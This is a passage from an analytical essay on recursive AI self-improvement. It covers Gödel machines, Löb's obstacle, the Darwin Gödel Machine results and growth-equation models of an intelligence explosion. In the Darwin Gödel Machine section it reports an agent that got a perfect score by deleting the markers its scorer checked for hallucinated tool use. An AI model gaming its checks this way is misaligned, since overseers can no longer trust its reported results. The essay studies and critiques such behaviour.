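The searcher gives longer proof techniques less of its time. If there are ten possible instructions, each extra instruction cuts a technique's share by a factor of ten, so a technique of 20 instructions gets about one part in 10²⁰ of the time. The search may therefore take roughly 10²⁰ times as long as running that technique alone.

This factor stays the same however hard the problem is, and computer scientists usually leave such constants out when they compare methods. Schmidhuber criticised earlier universal methods by Leonid Levin and Marcus Hutter for having hidden constants that were typically far greater than 10¹⁰⁰⁰. He hoped a Gödel machine could do better, because it can install a faster proof searcher once it has proved that doing so is worthwhile, though it has to find that proof with the slow searcher. He ends the paper by asking which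 useful theorems programmers should supply at the start so that a practical machine would not have to prove everything itself.

Schmidhuber also pointed out that small rewrites are often easier to justify than large ones. For example, if a machine controls a hungry agent with an empty fridge, and the shops close in half an hour, it can prove that the agent should set off now and leave the route until later. This is a fair point, but it makes the Gödel machine look more like a careful planner than the start of an intelligence explosion.

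Some real improvements can't be proved to be improvements. Gödel showed that any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and these may include statements about which program is better. A Gödel machine must ignore such improvements, as well as those whose proofs would take more time or memory than it has. Schmidhuber's answer was that if no proof exists, "then humans cannot do much either". But people constantly adopt improvements they can't prove, because they tried them and they worked. A Gödel machine could run trials too, but it could use the results to prove something about its expected reward only if someone had written axioms that connect the trials to future rewards.

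Nobody has such axioms for today's AI systems. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that lets a program test the code it writes. The tool may confuse the program, depending on how its underlying model was trained, even though it sounds like an obvious improvement.

### Can a machine prove that its successor is reliable?

A further problem would remain even if finding proofs took no computation. Suppose a machine reasons in a formal system S and is evaluating a successor that also reasons in S. The successor will rewrite itself whenever it proves that a rewrite is good. The first machine can easily establish that the successor will act only on what S proves. To conclude that these actions will be good, it must also establish that what S proves is true, and it can't check the proofs one at a time because the successor hasn't found them yet.

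The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a consistent system S can prove "if S proves this statement, then it is true" only for statements that S already proves. In *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, Halbach (2026) gives a short argument for the slightly weaker result that S can't prove this for every statement. He assumes that it can, and uses Gödel's method to construct a statement G that is equivalent, within S, to "S does not prove G". The following argument then works within S.

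1. If S proves G, then G is false, because G amounts to the claim that S does not prove it.
2. If S proves G, then G is true, by the assumption.
3. So S does not prove G.
4. But that is just what G amounts to, so S has now proved G.
5. S can recognise its own proofs, so it also proves that it proves G. This contradicts line 3.

So any system that proves its own reliability in this sense is inconsistent. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) applies this result to machines that build other machines. It studies agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so that the generations repeat like tiles on a floor. In the most straightforward setup, Löb's theorem prevents an agent from approving a successor that uses the same logic, a problem the paper calls the Löbian obstacle. A machine can prove that a weaker system is reliable,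 so it could give its successor a weaker logic than its own. But then each generation could prove less than the one before, whereas Good expected machines to design better machines.

Schmidhuber believed his design accounted for later generations, since a proof that a rewrite is useful has to cover all the rewrites that follow from it. His paper cites Gödel's theorem but not Löb's. The lever example avoids the obstacle because the new program never proves anything. But the obstacle seems to apply to one of his own examples of an easy proof, that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is useful. Finding rewrites sooner helps only if the rewrites are good, and the machine can't prove in general that they will be.

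It is also easy to err in the other direction. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, who worked at Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, showed that in one formal model, simple ways of letting an agent rely on its future versions allow it to put off an important task forever. For example, an agent must press a button once, on any day it likes. Today it concludes that tomorrow's version will press the button, so it doesn't. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, and so no version ever presses it. Fallenstein and Soares called this the procrastination paradox.

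They did not think real machines would rely entirely on proofs. In the abstract of their next report, which appears in MIRI's *New report* (2015), they argued that a machine can reason about a smarter successor only in general terms, because if it could predict the successor's actions in detail it would already be as smart. They named this the Vingean principle, after Vinge. They thought formal proof was the best available model of such reasoning and might teach us something about more realistic kinds.

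Later work made the obstacle look less serious. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* describes two constructions that avoid both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox, though few people regard them as final. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) recall that Stuart Armstrong had noticed by 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and they sketch some positive results for such agents. Löb's theorem therefore rules out a simple way for a machine to be certain that its successor is reliable, but the machine can still improve itself if it requires only a very high probability of this.

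### Testing instead of proving

The Darwin Gödel Machine of Zhang and colleagues uses no proofs and instead keeps the changes that work. It starts with a single coding agent, made up of a language model and a short Python program that lets the model run commands and edit files. The agent can edit the Python program, and therefore part of itself.

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours those that score well and have few working descendants, but every agent that is not yet perfect has some chance.
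2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of the parent's attempt at a task and proposes one improvement.
3. The parent writes this improvement into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it goes on to more tasks and joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, up from 20.0% for the original agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements were practical changes that a good engineer might have made. The agents learned to view and replace a few lines of a file instead of the whole file, to make several attempts at a problem, and to have a model choose the best one. Two of the best agent's ancestors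 scored lower than their own parents, and a system that kept only immediate improvements would have discarded them.

The team also tested whether self-modification mattered by running versions with parts of the method removed. The Polyglot scores here come from a sample of 50 tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| The starting agent, unchanged | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| The starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
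| Each change builds on the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Each change builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The full Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |

The second row matters most for the argument about recursion, because an agent that never got better at making changes still produced 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench. At most, the other 11 points came from agents becoming better at improving agents. Some of those 11 may instead have come from greater spending, since a full run cost about $22,000 and took two weeks, while a run with the fixed agent cost about $10,000. A more direct sign of recursion is that 51.3% of the new agents in the full version could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made every change.

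The final scores also warrant some caution. The best agent scored 38.0% on the Polyglot sample but only 30.7% on the whole benchmark, a drop we should expect when the winner is chosen on a small set of tasks, where luck affects the scores. Its advantage on SWE-bench carried over to a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where the score rose from 19.0% to 59.5%, but on Polyglot the changes raised the same model's score by barely one point.

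An agent that is judged by tests can raise its score without getting better at the task, as EURISKO had already shown. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to get the agents to stop inventing the results of tools they hadn't used. The scoring program looked for special markers in the agent's output, and one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers. Requiring a proof would not have prevented this, because removing the markers would have been a provable improvement for a Gödel machine with that score as its utility function.

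### What still stays fixed

The language model that did most of the agent's reasoning never changed. On SWE-bench it was a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Zhang and colleagues accept that it limits how far the system can go. The agents also couldn't change the rules for choosing parents or keeping the archive. Zhang and colleagues assumed that an agent that is better at programming tasks is better at improving itself. This is plausible when the improvements are programming tasks, but we can infer little from it about a system that would have to come up with new ideas about intelligence. The researchers left open whether a longer run would have produced further gains.

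Other systems loosen some of these limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Gödel Agent, which alters its own code while running, and Live-SWE-Agent, which improves its tools during a task. The survey also covers the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how well its descendants do. This is closer to Schmidhuber's original idea, because the value of a rewrite in his theorem includes everything it later makes possible. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that Gödel Agent and a newer system, Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves, with gains in more than one field. The paper calls such systems "fully open-ended".

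That seems premature. A system may be free to change every line of its code and still run out of useful changes, as EURISKO did. To show open-ended recursion, a run would have to keep producing improvements that made later ones possible, long after the easy ones were gone. We can't tell from 80 rounds with the same model whether that would happen. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting the agents rewrite the program that trains the model, but they didn't try it because training such models takes a great deal of computing power.

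## Whether each improvement makes the next one easier

Even if a system can rewrite itself, each improvement may be harder to make than the last. Self-improvement speeds up only if each gain helps enough with the next one to outweigh the loss of the easy gains. A short equation can state exactly how much is enough.

### The growth equation

Let I be the intelligence of the system that does the improving, measured on some scale, and suppose it grows at the rate

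dI/dt = c·I^k.

The constant c sets the overall speed. The number k, the returns exponent, measures how strongly the rate of progress depends on the intelligence reached so far. If k is 0, a clever system improves no faster than a dull one, and I rises in a straight line. If k is 1, twice the intelligence brings twice the progress. If I starts at 1, the solutions are

I(t) = e^(ct) when k = 1, and

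I(t) = [1 + (1 − k)ct]^(1/(1 − k)) for every other k.

When k is greater than 1, the bracket shrinks to zero and I becomes infinite at the time

T = 1/((k − 1)c).

If the starting value isn't 1, we replace c in the last formula with the proportional growth rate at the start. The table shows the results for a starting rate of 10% a year.

| k | 1 year | 5 years | 9 years | 9.9 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
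| ½ | 1.10 | 1.56 | 2.10 | 2.24 | 36 |
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.69 | 22,026 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 2 | 10 | 100 | infinite since year 10 |

After one year the three systems look almost the same. With k at ½, the system never stops improving, but its growth rate falls from 10% to under 2% by the end of the century. With k at 2, growth in the last tenth of a year is fast enough that most people would call it an explosion, and then the equation gives an infinite value. Nothing real becomes infinite, so this only means that growth continues until it meets some limit that the equation leaves out.

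A larger c makes everything happen sooner, but it can't turn a loop that fades into one that runs away. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a more detailed model, in which higher research productivity can speed up progress without making it self-amplifying. Fast progress is therefore weak evidence that k is above 1.

The value of k also depends on the scale. Suppose a program gains ten points a year on some test, so that k is 0. If every ten points represent a doubling of what the program can do, its capability is growing exponentially, and k is 1 on that scale. But switching to another scale with no upper limit can't remove a runaway, because a quantity that becomes infinite on one such scale becomes infinite on all of them. Much of the argument over whether returns to intelligence diminish is about what the variable I measures.

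### Moravec's equations

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, tried to express Vinge's idea mathematically. He let W be the world's knowledge and V the speed of its computers, and assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies the speed, so that V = e^W. As long as people do all the research at a steady pace, W grows linearly and V grows exponentially, which is Moore's law.

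He then assumed that computers do the research, so that knowledge (W) grows in proportion to their speed (V), or dW/dt = V. Because each addition to W multiplies V, dV/dt = V². This is the growth equation with k = 2, and V becomes infinite in a finite time. In the version he thought most realistic, people keep working while computers gradually overtake them, and dW/dt = 1 + V. For a long time V's growth is hard to distinguish from ordinary exponential growth, but V still becomes infinite in a finite time.

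Moravec defended V = e^W by imagining discoveries that don't interfere with one another. For example, a better sorting method may halve the computation a task needs, and a better chip layout may double the computation a given number of circuits can do, for a fourfold gain together. But he conceded that the assumption was "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete and searching a larger store of it takes more computation. When he tried weaker assumptions, he still got runaway growth with V = W², which might hold if the power of each computer and the number of computers both grew in step with knowledge, but not with V = W.

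In October 2003 he replaced these equations with a cleaner set. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, wrote the exponent as (n + 1)/n and found

x(t) = (n/(n − t))^n,

which becomes infinite at t = n. If n is 10, for example, k is 1.1. After one unit of time x has reached 2.87, compared with 2.72 for an exponential that starts at the same rate. After five units it has reached 1,024, compared with 148, and after ten it is infinite. Any exponent above 1 gives a runaway eventually, however small the excess. Moravec also looked at growth only slightly faster than proportional, dx/dt = x(1 + log x). This gives a double exponential, e^(e^t − 1), which is enormously fast but never infinite. Squaring the factor in brackets brings the runaway back.

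The equations show that little is needed to cross the threshold, but not whether real research crosses it. When people on the Extropians list found the 1999 version that November, Hal Finney, who had recently posted similar calculations, doubted that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to computing power. He expected diminishing returns, as well as losses from coordinating more and more computers and people. Another member thought the bigger problem was that such exercises reinvented fifty years of economic research on growth.

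### The engineer who becomes 1% smarter

Hanson had made the objection more precisely in his contribution to the 1998 debate. He thought some people pictured the runaway as a single engineer working to make itself 1% smarter. In this picture, intelligence multiplies productivity, so a smarter engineer finishes any mental task sooner, and becoming another 1% smarter is always equally hard. On these assumptions, each step takes about 1% less time than the last, and infinitely many steps would take only 101 times as long as the first. This corresponds to k = 2 in the growth equation.

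Hanson objected to the last assumption. A sensible engineer starts with the easiest improvements, so the ones that remain are harder. We can add this to the model by letting the difficulty of the next 1% grow as I^h, which makes the exponent k = 2 − h. If h is ½, there is still an explosion, though a slower one. If h is 1, a mind twice as clever finds its next 1% twice as hard, so every step takes the same time and growth is exponential. If h is greater than 1, each step takes longer than the last. Hanson's point therefore rules out an explosion only if the task gets harder at least as fast as the engineer gets smarter.

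He gave several reasons for thinking that it does:

- Students learn how to learn, but schools teach the most valuable concepts first, and the value of further schooling eventually falls off.
- Factory workers become more productive with practice, but the improvement typically slows down.
- Average IQ scores rose greatly during the twentieth century as people found better ways to think and teach, but they rose steadily and didn't accelerate.
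- Computers had made engineers much "smarter" for decades without speeding up Moore's law. "While engineers got smarter, their design tasks got harder."

Schooling and factory work are the weaker examples. A student's brain stays much the same, and Yudkowsky had relied on that difference when he contrasted human learning with a seed AI. The chip engineers are a better comparison because their tools came from their own work, although those tools supplied only part of what the work required.

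Hanson also considered whether Vinge's claim might be about the economy. Quicker calculations would make some kinds of production cheaper and raise the world's output once, but that doesn't imply faster growth afterwards. A larger economy might grow faster because of its size, but that effect would have existed for thousands of years, so it gives no reason to expect growth beyond the historical trend.

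### What would make a whole economy run away

Hanson (1998) had worked out the economic side a few months earlier in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, where he asked what a technology would have to do to make consumption per person grow extremely fast. In his model, an economy uses part of its capital, which includes skills as well as machines, to make more capital. Investors start with the best projects and work down until the return is barely worth having.

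He argued that growth depends on the worst project they still fund. If a technology makes a few projects wonderfully profitable, investors race to start them early, and the race uses up the extra profit. With his standard values for how people treat risk, the total return A on that worst project must satisfy

A = (p − n)/(i − s),

where p is the rate at which people discount the future, n is population growth, i is the share of a project's benefit that the investor keeps, and s is the share of capital that goes into making more capital. Hanson took p as 3%, n as 1.4% and, somewhat arbitrarily, i as 50%. For 1995 he estimated s at 34%, which gives a return of 10% and growth in consumption per person of 2% a year. If there were enough projects to keep the return on the worst of them at 32%, s would rise to 45% and growth to 13%. At a return of 160%, s would be 49% and growth about 77%.

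So the model allows an economic singularity, but only if a technology improves nearly every kind of investment at once. Bottlenecks make this difficult. Free electricity would hardly change the economy in the short term, because most of what customers pay for is transporting the electricity. Cheap computers are of limited use without people who understand both computers and the job at hand, and training those people takes years. Hanson thought no single technology was likely to raise growth quickly, though their accumulated effect might do so by about 2150 if trends since 1750 continued. His figure for 1750 came from only two countries, so 2150 is only a rough estimate.

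A machine that could do any intellectual job would be a much better candidate for making further improvements easier than the technologies Hanson had in mind, because it could do the work of the trained professionals whose scarcity holds back the computer. It would still need energy, materials and factories, and any of these could become the next bottleneck.

### Murphy's Counterpoint

Vinge himself suggested a reason the loop might fail. In his 1998 reply to Max More, he imagined that it was 2050, no Singularity had happened, and he had to explain why this had been obvious all along. His explanation was "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which states that the maximum effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. He didn't claim that this was true, and he admitted that he hadn't defined "effectiveness" quantitatively.

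Logarithmic returns don't necessarily rule out a Singularity, though they seem to. Let H be the power of the hardware and S = log H the effectiveness of the software. Doubling S requires squaring H, but whether this stops the self-improvement loop depends on how the software helps to build the next hardware.

If better software raises the percentage by which hardware improves each year, then dH/dt = c·S·H. Since S = log H, dividing both sides by H gives dS/dt = c·S. Effectiveness still grows exponentially, and hardware follows the double exponential that Moravec found in 2003.

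If each unit of effectiveness (S) adds only a fixed amount of hardware (H) per year, then dH/dt = c·log H, and progress is very slow. Going from a thousand units of hardware to a million doubles S. Doubling it again requires a trillion units and takes nearly half a million times as long.

Engineers have historically improved chips by percentages rather than fixed amounts, which favours the exponential case. But they did it with more and more people and money, so we can't infer from the record what a team of fixed size and budget would have achieved. Murphy's Counterpoint would rule out an infinite value in finite time in either case, but it would rule out a very fast rise only if improvements came in fixed amounts.

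Computer chess seems to show the same logarithmic pattern. In a January 2018 post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten plotted the ratings of chess programs from the 1980s onwards. Computing power and algorithmic efficiency had both grown exponentially, but the ratings rose in almost a straight line. Felten suggested that designing machines might follow the same pattern. If intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, it grows only like T·log T over time T, barely faster than a straight line. This is the crawling case of Murphy's Counterpoint. Felten thought it very plausible but said nobody could know for sure.

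The chess data are less discouraging than they look, because the Elo rating Felten used is a kind of logarithm. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64%, or odds of roughly 1.8 to 1. Each further 100 points multiplies the odds by the same factor, so a 200-point advantage gives odds of about 3.2 to 1. If a program's rating rises linearly, its odds of beating a fixed opponent therefore grow exponentially. Felten called the rating "the natural measure" of skill at chess, and for comparing players it probably is. To apply the result to self-improvement, we would need to know whether 100 more points' worth of design ability adds a fixed amount to the next machine's ability or multiplies it. We can't learn that from the chess data, because chess programs don't design their successors.

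### Engineers who run on their own chips

In the 1990s Yudkowsky presented an early version of the runaway by asking what happens to the doubling of computer performance once computers as capable as people do the research. In September 1998 Hanson called this the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth. Yudkowsky (2008) returned to the idea in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, explaining what he meant by recursion with a story about a man who earns $100,000 a year, buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and believes he has discovered compound interest. The man has raised his income once, to $100,500. To make it grow exponentially, he would have to keep reinvesting the proceeds.

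Yudkowsky tested for a real feedback loop by imagining that a man received a windfall and asking whether his later earnings would rise. He applied the same test to the chip maker Intel. He guessed that chips would double every nineteen months instead of eighteen if Intel's engineers had to use computers from 1998, and every seventeen months if they received sealed computers from 2018. He thought the change would be small because computing power was not what held the engineers back. A commenter objected that nobody could design or simulate modern chips on such old machines. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would cluster many of them and hardly notice the cost, though he admitted that he had no inside knowledge of the industry.

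He then supposed that the engineers were themselves programs running on the chips they designed, along with everyone else in the economy, and that they had equally fast robots. If computer speed is exponential in the time the engineers experience, y, then

dy/dt = e^y.

In this test, chips from six doublings in the future would now make the engineers think and progress 64 times as fast.

This is the same equation as Moravec's from 1999, with experienced time in place of knowledge, and it depends on the same generous assumption. If computer speed rose only in proportion to the research time spent, growth would be no faster than exponential. Hanson objected in the comments that a loop in which each factor helps the next need not accelerate, and that the model left out things even the simplest growth models usually include. Yudkowsky agreed that most self-improving programs would not take off,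 and that a loop could stall for a very long time if its output stopped rising. He also didn't think the scenario was realistic, because it made minds faster without making them better.

### Proportional returns and their critics

In his 2010 paper on the Singularity, the philosopher David Chalmers identified the assumption that Good's argument depends on most. His proportionality thesis states that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine 10% more intelligent than its designers can build one that is 10% more intelligent again, and each later machine can do the same, the improvement never stops. Chalmers also described how the thesis might fail. A gain of 10% might lead to one of 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Even after endless generations, the machines would be only about 21% more intelligent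 than the people who built the first one.

The thesis is about generations, so it doesn't specify how fast improvement happens over time. If every generation takes equally long, proportional gains mean k = 1. A runaway also requires each generation to take less time than the last.

Yudkowsky's 2013 report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* is about what he called the returns on cognitive reinvestment. He argued from human evolution that these returns do not fall off steeply. Within a few million years, our ancestors evolved brains about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, with some changes in design, and gained abilities that chimpanzees don't have at all. This is decent evidence that there is no barrier to further gains just above the chimpanzee level. It is weaker evidence about k, because natural selection produced these brains and did not become better at improving them as they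 improved.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) expresses the rate of improvement as optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once the machine does most of the design work, its optimization power grows roughly in proportion to its intelligence. Constant recalcitrance then gives exponential growth (k = 1), falling recalcitrance gives a runaway, and rising recalcitrance makes growth fade.

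The philosopher David Thorstad made the fullest attack on these assumptions in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022). He granted that machines might approach human intelligence and questioned only the growth that was supposed to follow. He noted that even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years. On Bostrom's model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting value within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thought such claims needed extraordinary evidence. He cited a well-known 1960 model that fitted the growth of the world's population up to then and had it reach infinity by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

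One of his main arguments was that good ideas become harder to find. He compared research to fishing in a deep pond, where the fish in the shallows are soon gone. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. He thought that machines doing AI research would face the same difficulty, since it comes from the problem rather than the researcher.

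Bottlenecks could also limit self-improvement. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time can be cut to almost zero but the other tenth can't be reduced, the whole algorithm will never run more than ten times as fast. Speeding up the nine-tenths by a factor of ten already makes the whole run more than five times as fast, and speeding up that part by a further factor of a million can't double the overall speed again. An AI could therefore be brilliant at improving most of its own workings and still be held back by the parts it couldn't improve.

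Thorstad concluded that even a slow decline in research productivity, compounded over many rounds, would greatly slow the growth of intelligence. That is true if the amount of research stays the same, but in a self-improving system it grows. Some of the explosive-growth models he cites already include declining productivity.

### When ideas get harder to find

Economists have a standard way to compare the two effects, based on a 1995 model by Charles Jones. Let A be the level of a technology and R the amount of research effort. Then

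dA/dt = A^(1−β)·R^λ.

The number β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the technology improves. The number λ is below 1 if doubling the research yields less than twice the progress, for example because people duplicate one another's work. With a fixed amount of research, k is 1 − β, so growth fades whenever β is positive. But suppose the technology does the research, so that R rises in proportion to A. Substituting A for R gives

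k = 1 + λ − β.

Growth now runs away if λ/β exceeds 1. When the technology has been improving at a steady rate, this ratio is the number of times it has doubled for every doubling of research effort.

One of Thorstad's examples supports the other side when put into this formula. Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two other economists studied Moore's law in a 2020 paper on whether ideas are getting harder to find. Thorstad reports their finding that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so keeping chips improving at a steady rate took about eighteen times the effort. Eighteenfold is a little over four doublings. If chips doubled every two years, they went through about twenty-one doublings in the same period, so they improved much faster than ideas got harder to find, and λ/β is roughly 5.

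This shows that a large fall in research productivity doesn't count against a runaway unless it is large compared with the improvement in the technology over the same period. It doesn't show that a chip industry staffed by its own chips would have improved at a runaway pace. The formula assumes that research effort grows in proportion to the technology, but factories, materials and experiments made up much of the effort, and better chips don't provide those by themselves.

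### Estimates for AI research

Since about 2023, several researchers have tried to estimate λ/β for AI software, the algorithms and training methods that get more ability out of the same computers. Software is the natural place to look for a runaway because improving it requires no new factories. In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group, argued that the returns might be high enough for progress to accelerate once AI did all the research. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) modelled how such an acceleration might unfold. Both papers rely heavily on estimates that Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024, so they aren't independent evidence about the returns.

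These estimates are very uncertain. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) found that earlier estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models all left a substantial probability that the ratio was above 1. They thought the evidence couldn't support a firm conclusion, because the data were too weak and the models matched real research too poorly.

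Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) made the most complete attempt so far in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They follow the loop from better algorithms to more capable models, and from those models to faster research, instead of assuming that research effort rises in proportion to the technology. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. Their argument, slightly simplified, is as follows.

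1. Suppose models become one index point more capable, and this makes research effort more effective by some fraction x.
2. More research effort makes the algorithms more efficient. Algorithms have been getting about three times as efficient each year while staff and computing power for experiments have also roughly tripled, so λ/β is about 1, and efficiency rises by x as well.
3. More efficient algorithms make more capable models. From the historical relation between computing power and the index, a small fractional gain x is worth about 6.5x points.
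4. The loop sustains itself if this is more than the one point it started with, so x must be greater than about 0.15.

In other words, every point on the index has to make AI research at least 15% more productive. One point is the difference between Anthropic's successive models Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. For a rough estimate of the real figure, Cunningham and colleagues accepted Anthropic engineers' reports that they worked four times as fast with AI. Claude Opus 4.8 is sixteen points above the model that Anthropic released with its first coding agent in February 2025, when AI perhaps didn't speed up engineers at all. A fourfold speedup over sixteen points is about 9% a point. Reaching 15% a point would have required a speedup of more than ninefold.

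At 9%, one extra point leads to a little less than 0.6 of a further point, which leads to about 0.3 more, and so on. A gain from outside the loop would eventually grow to more than twice its size and then level off. Cunningham and colleagues therefore concluded that the loop was not yet self-sustaining, though it appeared to be getting stronger. They thought the fourfold speed-up was very likely an overestimate, which would make the true figure lower. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest points may be worth much more than the early ones. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

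The conclusion also depends on the efficiency estimate in step 2. The threefold yearly gain comes from a 2024 estimate of progress in one stage of training, while a 2026 estimate for the whole process is tenfold. With the tenfold figure, and research effort still tripling each year, λ/β becomes about 2.1 and the threshold falls to roughly 7%, below the 9% that Cunningham and colleagues calculated. If algorithms get only 2.5 times as efficient each year, as another study found for the largest models, the threshold rises to about 18%, above that 9%.

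A loop that crosses the threshold may not stay past it, because k can change. Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary crossing a growth spurt. They give the example of a program with two necessary parts, only one of which AI can improve. As that part takes less computing, the other comes to account for nearly all of the computing the program needs, and progress stalls, as in Thorstad's example of the algorithm. Some parts also have little room for improvement. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can only become twice as efficient. And many improvements to algorithms have helped mainly in very large training runs, so AI researchers might discover excellent methods and then have to wait for enough computers to use them.

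More capable models also earn more revenue, which pays for more computers and data, creating another feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues expect this loop to be slower, but it could keep progress accelerating when better algorithms alone would not. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* adds a loop between organisations, in which companies learn from one another's improvements. The field as a whole may then see runaway improvement even though no single company could achieve it alone.

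Two members of Cunningham's group, writing in July 2026 for METR, which measures what AI systems can do, called their numbers "very loose" and a first draft. They didn't find the evidence for any bottleneck overwhelming, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The largest gap is in step 1, because almost nobody has measured how much one more point of capability speeds up research. The companies could measure this by giving comparable research teams models of different strengths and recording how much each team gets done.

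## How long each round of improvement takes

The growth equation can show that self-improvement would keep accelerating, but not whether that would take four years or four centuries. The timescale depends on the initial speed of the process, which has to be measured. Most writers of the period used the steady doubling of computer speed, which anyone could look up.

### The halving series

The best-known calculation opens Yudkowsky's essay "Staring into the Singularity". He announced the essay in November 1996 in *Sites*, a message to the Extropians list (Yudkowsky, 1996), and was still revising it when he issued *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (Yudkowsky, 2001). He first supposes that computing speed doubles every two years, then every two years of work, and finally every two subjective years of work, meaning two years as the researchers experience them.

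The last change matters if the researchers are programs running on the computers they improve. Once AIs as capable as people take over the research, they need two years for the first doubling. They then think twice as fast, so their next two subjective years fit into one calendar year, the next two into six months, and so on. The total is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

However many rounds we add, the sum never exceeds four years, so computing speed passes every finite value by then.

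This is the growth equation with k = 2, because the yearly percentage growth in speed is proportional to the speed. In the series, the AIs finish a whole round before they move to the faster computers. If they could use every small gain immediately, they would be working faster by halfway through the first round. A two-year doubling time means a starting rate of ln 2/2, or about 35% a year, so the formula T = 1/((k − 1)c) gives 2/ln 2, or about 2.9 years.

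Yudkowsky called this projection pessimistic, since the AIs become faster but no cleverer. It is very generous in another respect, because it assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thought. If each doubling took 50% more thought than the one before, the first three rounds would last 2, 1.5 and 1.125 years, and all the rounds together would take eight years. If each took twice as much, every round would last two years and there would be no runaway.

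The series also assumes that a doubling requires only thought. The eleventh round lasts about 17 hours and the twenty-first about a minute. In that minute the AIs would have to design a new chip, manufacture it and move themselves onto it.

The argument also assumes that the doublings can continue. Papworth (2005) quoted the opening in a blog post, *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, and was reminded of an old joke. In the joke, the number of Elvis impersonators has grown from 170 to at least 85,000, so at that rate they will make up a third of the world's population by 2019.

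Hanson took the argument more seriously. On 18 September 1998, in one of the list messages by Finney and colleagues, he asked whose thinking was supposed to determine the pace of improvement. If it was all of humanity's, the tripling of the population since 1930 should have shortened the doubling time of computer hardware, but it hadn't. If it was only hardware designers', doubling their number the next year should halve the doubling time, which he didn't expect.

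Yudkowsky replied the same day that he had meant the passage to illustrate positive feedback, not as a technical argument. He agreed that nothing justified assuming that the doubling time would stay at eighteen months forever (the figure he used in his reply), or that AIs would have exactly human abilities. He argued that once technology can speed up the researchers, we can no longer predict their speed from the record of unaided human progress. This seems right, but it leaves the four-year figure unsupported.

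### Solomonoff's infinity point

Ray Solomonoff, who had founded a mathematical theory of how machines can learn from data, reached an infinite value eleven years before Yudkowsky, using a different model. In Solomonoff (1985), *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the machines get cheaper rather than think faster, so the same budget buys more of them each year.

Let N be the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and let x be the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the yearly spending on AI researchers, scaled so that R = 1 would buy, at the starting price, the equivalent of the whole human community in one year. Then

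dN/dt = R·x, and

d(ln x)/dt = A·N.

The first equation says that money buys researchers. According to the second, computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff took the cost of computing to halve every four years with only the human community at work, which makes A equal to (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives x in terms of N, and then

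dN/dt = A(N² − 1)/2 + R.

When N is large, the N² term dominates, so this too is growth with k = 2. N becomes infinite however small the budget is. Solomonoff calculates that this takes 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01, so cutting the budget to a hundredth delays the result by only about 17 years. An exact solution gives about a tenth of a year less in each case.

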